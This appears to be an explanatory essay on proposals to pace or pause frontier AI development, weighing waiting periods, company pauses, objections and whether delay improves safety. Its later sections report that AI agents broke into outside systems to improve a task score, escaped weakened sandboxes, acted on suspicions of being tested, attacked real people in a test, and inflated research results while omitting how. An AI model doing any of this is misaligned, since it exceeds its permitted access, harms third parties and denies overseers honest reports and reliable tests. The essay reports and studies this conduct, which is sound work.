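Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait slows development more as recursive self-improvement shortens the time between models. If research stopped entirely during a 60-day wait, the wait would lengthen a one-year development cycle by about a sixth and triple a one-month cycle.

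In practice research would not stop, because the company could go on using its previous model. Two analyses estimate the resulting delay.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 126 days |

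The figures in the last column come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another, but much shorter than all the waits added together because the older model is only slightly worse than the new one. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their similar results are weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version applies only to significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

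Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide the one or two years that Amodei hopes for. That is a good reason for a longer wait, which Amodei's outline would allow the agency to impose. Lifland thinks the initial period is a useful first step but would also lengthen it.

### What the companies have done voluntarily

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The company calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 days for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic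 is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to about 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right,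 since a delay can set a company back against its competitors without doing much to slow AI. The security repairs are useful even if the delay has little effect on AI progress.

Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, a practice that the White House Accord of September encourages across the industry. After Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment in October, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A regulator limiting the pace of AI development would need this kind of information.

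OpenAI's pauses were responses to problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

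These steps show that a leading company can stop for a week or two and stay in business. They are much weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay, or that its rivals would use the time to do anything except catch up.

### Building the means to slow down first

People who doubt that AI development should slow down now can still support what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". OpenAI took a position of this kind in June 2026, when it called for an international body able to slow development. Its governance framework, published the same month, would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the framework reads like a list of obligations, although they have to be met in sequence and some depend on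 steps it does not mention.

That objection helps explain why preparation cannot wait. An order to slow down needs an agency with legal authority, inspectors who know what to look for, and measurements that companies can't easily manipulate. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent, and it is not yet clear which methods are possible. Amodei notes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to something that rivals a country of geniuses. If governments began building these tools only after clear evidence of danger, they might finish too late, whereas building them early would waste some money and effort if the danger never came. OpenAI's September pause is a small example of why early preparation helps, since stopping quickly is easier once a company has a system for doing it. Lifland similarly values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as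 practice.

People can accept this case without believing that AI is about to escape control, which matters because some researchers distrust the companies' warnings. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, only days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thought the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Someone who agreed with Riedl could still want public inspectors, if only to find out whether the companies were exaggerating.

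Preparation has its own risks. A body with the power to slow AI could use it for political reasons or to protect the leading companies. Work on the tools could also become an excuse to delay using them, which would not satisfy prohibitionists such as Miotti. Amodei's waiting period would partly avoid this second problem because it would start whenever a company trained a much stronger model, so nobody would first have to declare an emergency.

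## The case against collective limits on AI development

Plans for a prohibition, a verified slowdown or pacing all assume that companies left to compete would develop AI too fast. Many people in technology and the Trump administration reject that assumption, or accept it but still oppose an agreement. Some think AI will not take control of anything. Others take the danger seriously but expect limits to fail or cause other harms, and a few think superintelligence is worth the risk.

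### Acceleration

Accelerationists want AI to develop faster because they think technology is the main reason people live longer and richer lives than their ancestors. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which the investor Marc Andreessen published about seven months after the open letter that called for a pause. Andreessen sees intelligence as the main driver of progress. He argues that slowing AI delays the cures and inventions it would have produced, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

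His main historical example is nuclear power. Many countries limited its use out of caution and kept burning coal. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fear of a rare and visible disaster therefore led to many more deaths than it prevented. Slowing AI could repeat the mistake. If it delayed a drug by five years, the patients who would have lived could not be identified, and nobody would blame the regulator for their deaths.

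This is a good reason to demand that anyone proposing a limit account for its downsides. It is a less convincing reason to have no limits, because people could still compare nuclear power with coal and change their minds after even the worst reactor accident, which they might be unable to do after AI disempowered them. Carlsmith understands why people apply their general views on regulation to AI, but thinks that a danger to the whole species is unusual enough to judge separately. Accelerationists have dismissed Kokotajlo's Plan A as "doomer" thinking, but he wants the same abundance they do, and told Semafor that to benefit from it "you need to avoid the risks involved". According to the article, existing models could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided that companies kept building data centres. If so, a pause would do less harm than accelerationists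 fear, though people would still have to wait for the benefits that only more capable systems can provide.

Andreessen sees no such trade-off, because he denies the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, since AI is a machine without motives and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The Hugging Face breach undermines this argument, though it does not show that AI could overpower humanity. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems because doing so would improve their score on a task, and this did not require them to be alive or to crave power.

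In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), the founders of Mechanize argue that full automation will come whatever anyone decides, and that people should hasten it because it will do much more good than harm. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley rather than a ship with a captain. As evidence, they point out that inventors who never met have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and that peoples in the Americas developed farming and cities without any contact with Eurasia. Two of the founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, previously ran the research group Epoch AI, and described Mechanize to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as dedicated to automating all work. Their co-founder Matthew Barnett also thinks that peaceful disempowerment could be good.

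Unlike Andreessen's argument, this argument is mostly that limits cannot work. But even if the outcome is inevitable, its timing can change, as the founders accept when they try to bring it forward. Their argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a slowdown of five or ten years. Supporters of a slowdown usually expect superintelligence to arrive eventually and want reliable ways of aligning it to exist first.

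Other accelerationists accept the danger but would take the risk. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on chips steadily improving, a trend known as Moore's law, and on a huge rise in investment that could easily lose momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Because restarting would then be hard, a pause meant to last two years might last for decades.

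A supporter of limits can agree with much of this. Whether a risk is worth taking depends on how large it is and how quickly more time would reduce it, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate when to launch. The fear of an AI winter applies mainly to a full halt, since under pacing companies could keep earning money from their models and building better ones. The argument from consent is harder for wolajacy to answer, because even if someone may reasonably choose to take a dangerous leap, this one would take everyone else along.

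### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that AI needs a special regime of limits on development, though they are not accelerationists and support a good deal of regulation. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so and stayed under human control.

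1. Inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around it are separate steps, and the last is slow. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to make good use of it.
2. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis turned out to miss two-thirds of cases, and failures like this make the next buyer more careful.
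3. AI can therefore become much more capable without becoming much more powerful. A system controls money or machinery only if people let it, and employers, insurers, courts and regulators can all refuse.
4. Developers cannot make a model safe on its own, because safety depends on facts the model does not have. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so spam filters and other defences further along have to do much of the work.
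5. Governments should invest in *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. Restricting development would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and a single leak could then undo the protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents and misuse, and want governments to prepare for them. They consider a catastrophe in which a misaligned system escapes everyone's control speculative, because the system would first have to gain a great deal of power without having shown that it was reliable. They mainly deny this danger, but they also argue that restrictions would make the more ordinary ones worse.

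The progress of 2026 is hard to reconcile with part of this view. Amodei notes that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Factories adopted electricity far more slowly. But many other workplaces have changed much less. When Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI at work every day objected, "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current models lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result, but he stands by his forecast.

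Narayanan and Kapoor respond to evidence of rapid progress by saying they never predicted that capabilities would advance slowly. Their thesis is about the steps between building a capable model and changing society. In late 2025 they also explained what would change their minds. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues, both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. If companies built and deployed such a system in the near future, it would not be normal. Both sides also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They disagree mostly about whether strong AGI is close.

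The reply works well for hospitals and law firms, but less well for AI companies, which are the first users of the models they develop. A company that gives its own research to a new model does not need an insurer's approval or have to wait for customers to reorganise. If AI speeds up AI research, the most important adoption could happen inside a few companies before the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on have anything to refuse. The Hugging Face breach also counts against the third step of their argument, because nobody granted the agents the access they took.

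This year's events gave more support to the case for resilience. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency group to review such incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor would want society to respond this way, with defenders learning of a weakness before anyone can exploit it.

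It also shows that resilience needs early warning and time. The defenders heard first because the company that found the weakness chose to tell them, and replacing an encryption standard takes years. Slower AI development would give defenders more time, so governments could pursue resilience and pacing together. Resilience cannot replace prevention if people could not recover from the failure, and the two sides disagree about whether AI could cause such a failure.

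### Whether it is too early to pause

Erdil has since left Mechanize's line of work for a research job at Google DeepMind, and in November 2026 he made a more cautious objection to a pause. Patel (2026) invited him to discuss it with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* and was surprised by how much they agreed on.

Their main disagreement is about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI recursively improves itself with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, so all the gains come from using them more efficiently. If the cycle continued long enough, it might produce ten years of progress in six months.

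Whether this happens depends largely on diminishing returns. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each generation of AIs more than offsets the extra work needed for the next improvement, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AIs get better at finding them, and the explosion fizzles out. A shortage of chips for experiments could have the same effect.

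Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that the cycle would run for long. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated during 2027, about a year earlier than his previous median. Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040. That is much sooner than the three decades to artificial general intelligence claimed at the start of his earlier interview with Patel, though the two milestones may not be identical.

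| Question | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | Over 50% |
| When the decisive step is expected | Full automation of work around 2040 (median) | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| Whether civilisation needs a serious plan | Yes | Yes |

Erdil does not expect progress to stall in the meantime. He predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. He objects to the timing of a pause, not to the idea that AI could be dangerous. Timing matters a great deal if an agreement can last only a few years. Patel gave the episode the tagline "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," which points to one reason for waiting. Voters who had not yet seen what AI could do might soon demand an end to the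 pause, and it would be hard to call a second one.

That is a strong point against an immediate and complete halt, but not a reason to do nothing, because Erdil's own odds are high by the usual standards of public safety. An intelligence explosion need not end in extinction, and the debaters also disagreed about how kindly a vast population of future AIs would treat people, given that current ones mostly seem nice. But a one-in-five chance of losing the opportunity to prepare is a good reason to prepare now. The debaters came close to agreeing on this, since both think the world needs a sensible plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty.

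Other forecasters would leave even less time. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke for himself. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would no longer dare to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. People who care mainly about beating China therefore also have a reason to support a pause.

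### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of his council on science and technology, thinks limits would mainly benefit the companies asking for them. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". Sacks wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

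Fixed compliance costs weigh most heavily on smaller developers. If an audit cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to a training budget of $1 billion but only 0.05% to a budget of $10 billion. Regulation can also serve businesses that want less competition. *Why AI Will Save the World* borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "Baptists and bootleggers", the two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely wanted to save people from drink, while the bootleggers wanted to sell it without legal competition. Andreessen thinks AI regulation attracts both kinds of supporter, and that the bootleggers usually win. Even sincere campaigners are open to this criticism, because they can help a cartel without meaning to.

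*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by Erick Erickson, develops the charge. Erickson credits the column almost entirely to Anthropic's Claude. It cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which the airlines had captured and which never approved a new trunk carrier in forty years. It also cites Amodei's statement that government mediation would help the companies coordinate without breaking competition law. Sacks had already told the companies to stop pretending they needed an exemption from that law to "form a cartel". Sacks also denies that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, is independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

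Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability instead of a system of approvals, so that companies pay for the harm their products cause. Sacks thinks companies that believe they are going too fast should slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return. Liability has an advantage over audits because it grows with the damage a product does, so it is less of a burden on a small firm with a harmless product. The European Union will apply its own strict liability rules from 9 December 2026.

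However, liability is a weak protection against the worst outcomes. A company worth $1 trillion that risked doing $10 trillion of damage could pay at most about a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to be careful. If people permanently lost control of AI, courts might be unable to make anyone pay. And if one company slowed down alone, the others would keep racing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares much of Sacks's suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion, that the companies' self-interest is a reason for governments to regulate them rather than leave them alone. Karpf argues that nobody should rely on Anthropic's chief executive to restrain the industry, because Anthropic is winning the race. But Karpf also calls leaving a handful of companies to race without rules "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

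The details of a law matter more than its supporters' motives. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect most startups, and Amodei's outline is about frontier models. His outline would also keep companies liable if they failed to take reasonable care, which answers part of Sacks's complaint. But safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, since anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards. Extending the rules to those models would close a gap in safety but make Sacks's objection much stronger.

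Sacks's charge applies better to some limits than to others. An incumbent could profit from licences and audits, but it is hard to see how Anthropic would profit from MIRI's ban, which would forbid the models its investors are paying for. Some opponents fear a worse kind of capture, in which the body that limits AI becomes a global tyranny, but his complaint does not depend on that.

The charge is that these limits, proposed by these companies, would not help, which leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Sacks goes further in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, where he suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown and says, "I think this is becoming a panic." The two claims need different evidence, because even if Amodei's plan were written entirely for Anthropic's benefit, the danger could still be real and a better law might reduce it.

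### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, take the danger as seriously as most supporters of limits do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that states can restrain one another without first agreeing on a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

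"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it might dominate everyone else. If it loses control of the system, other states may suffer too. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it has a strong reason to stop the project. It also has the means, because large data centres are difficult to hide or defend. It could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack the data centres as a last resort. Since the rival knows this, it should decide not to rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that major powers are already roughly in this position.

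This idea is attractive because it doesn't require countries to trust each other. Carlsmith grants that such a regime could grow fairly naturally out of existing rivalries, without a new authority to impose it. But he calls it "dangerously unstable", partly because it would fail if countries developed good defences against sabotage.

A simple model shows why defences matter so much. Suppose a government would gain *V* from a successful project and lose *L* if a rival sabotaged it, and that sabotage works with probability *q*. The project is worth attempting if

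(1 − *q*)*V* > *qL*, or equivalently *q* < *V*/(*V* + *L*)

If a government stands to gain three times as much from superintelligence as it would lose in a failed attempt to build it, sabotage has to work more than 75% of the time to deter the attempt. If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage has to work about 91% of the time. A larger expected gain therefore requires a more reliable threat, and every improvement in the government's defences makes the threat less reliable.

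The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, but a state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, using uncertain intelligence about how close the rival is. It may have nothing left to threaten if it waits too long, or start a war over an ordinary training run if it acts too early. A software-only singularity would make the timing even harder to judge, because the decisive progress could happen within months inside existing data centres, with no new construction for satellites to photograph. Carlsmith warns more generally that enforcing restraint by attack could lead to a war between great powers, which might also endanger humanity's future.

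Deterrence between states also does little about a race between companies in the same country. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep competing until a foreign government felt threatened enough to interfere, and even then both might rebuild. Plan A instead uses the threat of destruction as insurance in case an agreement collapses.

In response to the charge of instability, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear in advance which projects would provoke a response and how it would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and make their projects easier for rivals to observe. Each of these measures would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. But they would also require rival governments to discuss what counts as a dangerous project and to let each other see some of what they are building, which are two of the hardest things to settle in a treaty.

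## Whether extra time would make advanced AI safer

Delay makes advanced AI safer only if researchers use the time to learn things they would otherwise have learned too late, and if those lessons still apply to the more capable systems that follow. Arguments for delay assume that the danger will fall in the meantime, but a company could postpone its next model by a year, learn nothing about alignment, and then build something just as dangerous.

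### What researchers can learn from today's models

Amodei thinks extra time is useful now because researchers can learn a lot about alignment from today's models, unlike those of 2023. He claims that one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk, but this is an informed guess, since nobody has measured how quickly such research makes AI safer.

Amodei's reasoning can also be used against him. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence by studying today's. He can reply that the worrying behaviour has now appeared, in systems that deceive, cheat and break into other companies' networks. That is a good reply if misalignment worsens gradually, but not if the hardest problems appear only once a system could overpower people, as MIRI's researchers expect.

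Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. As Carlsmith describes their plan, people would use a pause to enhance human intelligence, and the smarter humans would then work on the problem. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains in software might be faster, but by one 2025 estimate fewer than 500 people work on it directly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one or two extra years would do very little to make AI safer.

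Others think safety research advances only when companies build stronger models, which show new kinds of failure and can do some of the research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. A ban that had stopped AI development a few years ago would have prevented this experiment.

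But this is a better argument against an early freeze than against a slower pace. Researchers can't study a stronger model until somebody builds it, but a slower pace would give them more time to study it before its successor arrives. Carlsmith favours limits that apply at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet. He expects the first few years of delay to be the most valuable because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first.

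### How quickly models are improving in safety tests

Some measures of safety have improved very quickly. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system. Jailbreaks mostly concern misuse by people, so this progress is weak evidence about what a model would do on its own initiative.

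In a test closer to loss of control, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports a lower tendency to escape.

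A nearly thirteenfold fall within months suggests that developers can correct a dangerous behavior quickly once they know about it. If they could do the same for other behaviors, even a short delay might help a lot. However, Anthropic achieved this without a long slowdown, so an opponent of limits could cite the same figures as evidence that safety work keeps up without one. Almost all of the fall had also happened by Claude Opus 5.5, which came out between the two models and scored 3.3%.

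### Why a good result is hard to trust

A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside them. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports this result, also states that "alignment is not solved".

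Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios. It breaks the rules at rate *a* when it is suspicious and at rate *b* when it is not. The tester sees only the average:

*observed rate* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the observed 3.1% is also its rate of rule-breaking when it doesn't suspect one. But if it is suspicious in 96% of cases and never breaks the rules in those, it must break them in about 78% of the rest (3.1% ÷ 4%). Nothing suggests that the true figure is near that high. The calculation combines results from two different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. But when models are nearly always suspicious, a low average can't rule out frequent rule-breaking in the few cases where they are not.

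Anthropic measures more directly how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how far awareness of a test shaped a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped such a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

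Extra time may or may not make advanced AI safer. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may therefore be more dangerous.

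Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model that expects a test has a reason to behave well whatever its goals. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

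The disagreement matters for any plan that lifts limits when AI becomes safer, because someone has to be able to tell when that has happened. Better tests may be the most urgent use of extra time, though they may also bring bad news. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The models had not necessarily become more dangerous, but the company had learned that its earlier estimate was too confident, which is useful to know before building a stronger model.

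Even an accurate estimate might not hold for later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its safety argument partly on experience with the company's earlier models, and lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, MIRI would be right that years of good results from weaker systems could mislead people about the next one.

### How much AI changes in a year

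The value of a delay also depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a year that gives

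2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

so models could handle tasks ten times as long after one year and a hundred times as long after two. If pacing stretched the doubling time to 7.2 months, the tenfold increase would take two years instead of one. Safety researchers would have an extra year to study the models in between.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days for models released since 2024, so the November figure does not by itself show a further acceleration. The same proportional increase in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that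 at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times those that OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times those that Google reports.

Other evidence does suggest that AI research has sped up. OpenAI tracks how badly its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR also found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and reports that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding because Anthropic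 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Whether AI can do the safety research

A short delay could be much more useful if AI did most of the safety work. But AI is best at tasks whose results a computer can check, and safety research often depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Anthropic's models beat two human researchers on a safety problem whose results could be scored, and AI will probably speed up this kind of safety research first.

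Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a training technique. The models had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. Epoch judged them against a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

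Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Two newer models still did not fully match the human method, even though their training data probably included it, so implementing a good idea was difficult as well as coming up with one.

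How the models reported their work is more worrying for safety research. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Epoch's researchers caught this because they could recheck the results. A misleading claim that a new method makes AI honest would be much harder to catch, since researchers have no agreed measure of honesty.

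These results suggest that AI research is not yet fully automated, and Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* But a dangerous gap between capabilities and safety can open without full automation. If AI doubles the speed of coding and experiments while people still have to judge whether the results are safe, capabilities will pull ahead. This is a stronger reason to pace AI development now than any forecast about 2027, though it would weaken if AI became as good at safety research as it is at software.

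### The Institute for Progress on pacing

IFP examined the three claims behind the employees' letter of July 2026. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, and cited a simple METR forecast that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. It considered the second claim, that automation would pose serious risks, plausible but hard to measure. The third claim was that the option to pace AI development is a good response, and IFP concluded that this depends on how governments do it.

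IFP wants governments to specify in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, which could include bringing existing AI to more users, making models safer, or helping society withstand their failures. AI might still advance much faster than it does today, but IFP wants to avoid daily or weekly jumps like the one in cyber capabilities that came with Claude Mythos.

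This plan reflects the fact that extra time helps only if people use it well. If a rule only delayed the next model, a company could use the wait to work on products or prepare an even larger training run. But IFP does not estimate how much safer its version of pacing would make AI, or say where the thresholds should be or how best to divide the resources. It recommends 23 preparatory steps, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and most of them would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. It also warns that governments without a plan might react to an accident with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

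### Overhang

Critics of a pause also argue that it could make the eventual danger worse by building up an overhang. Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size for two years, but factories go on making chips and researchers go on improving their methods. If the stock of chips doubles each year, there are four times as many at the end. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes each chip eight times as useful after two years. When the ban ends, a company could make a single jump equivalent to

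4 × 8 = 32 times

the computing power of its last model. Without the ban, companies might have covered the same distance in five doublings, with a chance to notice a problem after each one.

A two-year pause would not produce a more powerful model than a race would have produced by the same date, because the race would have had at least as many chips and methods at least as good. People would lose the experience they would have gained with the models in between. In return, they could do two years of safety research, though only on older systems.

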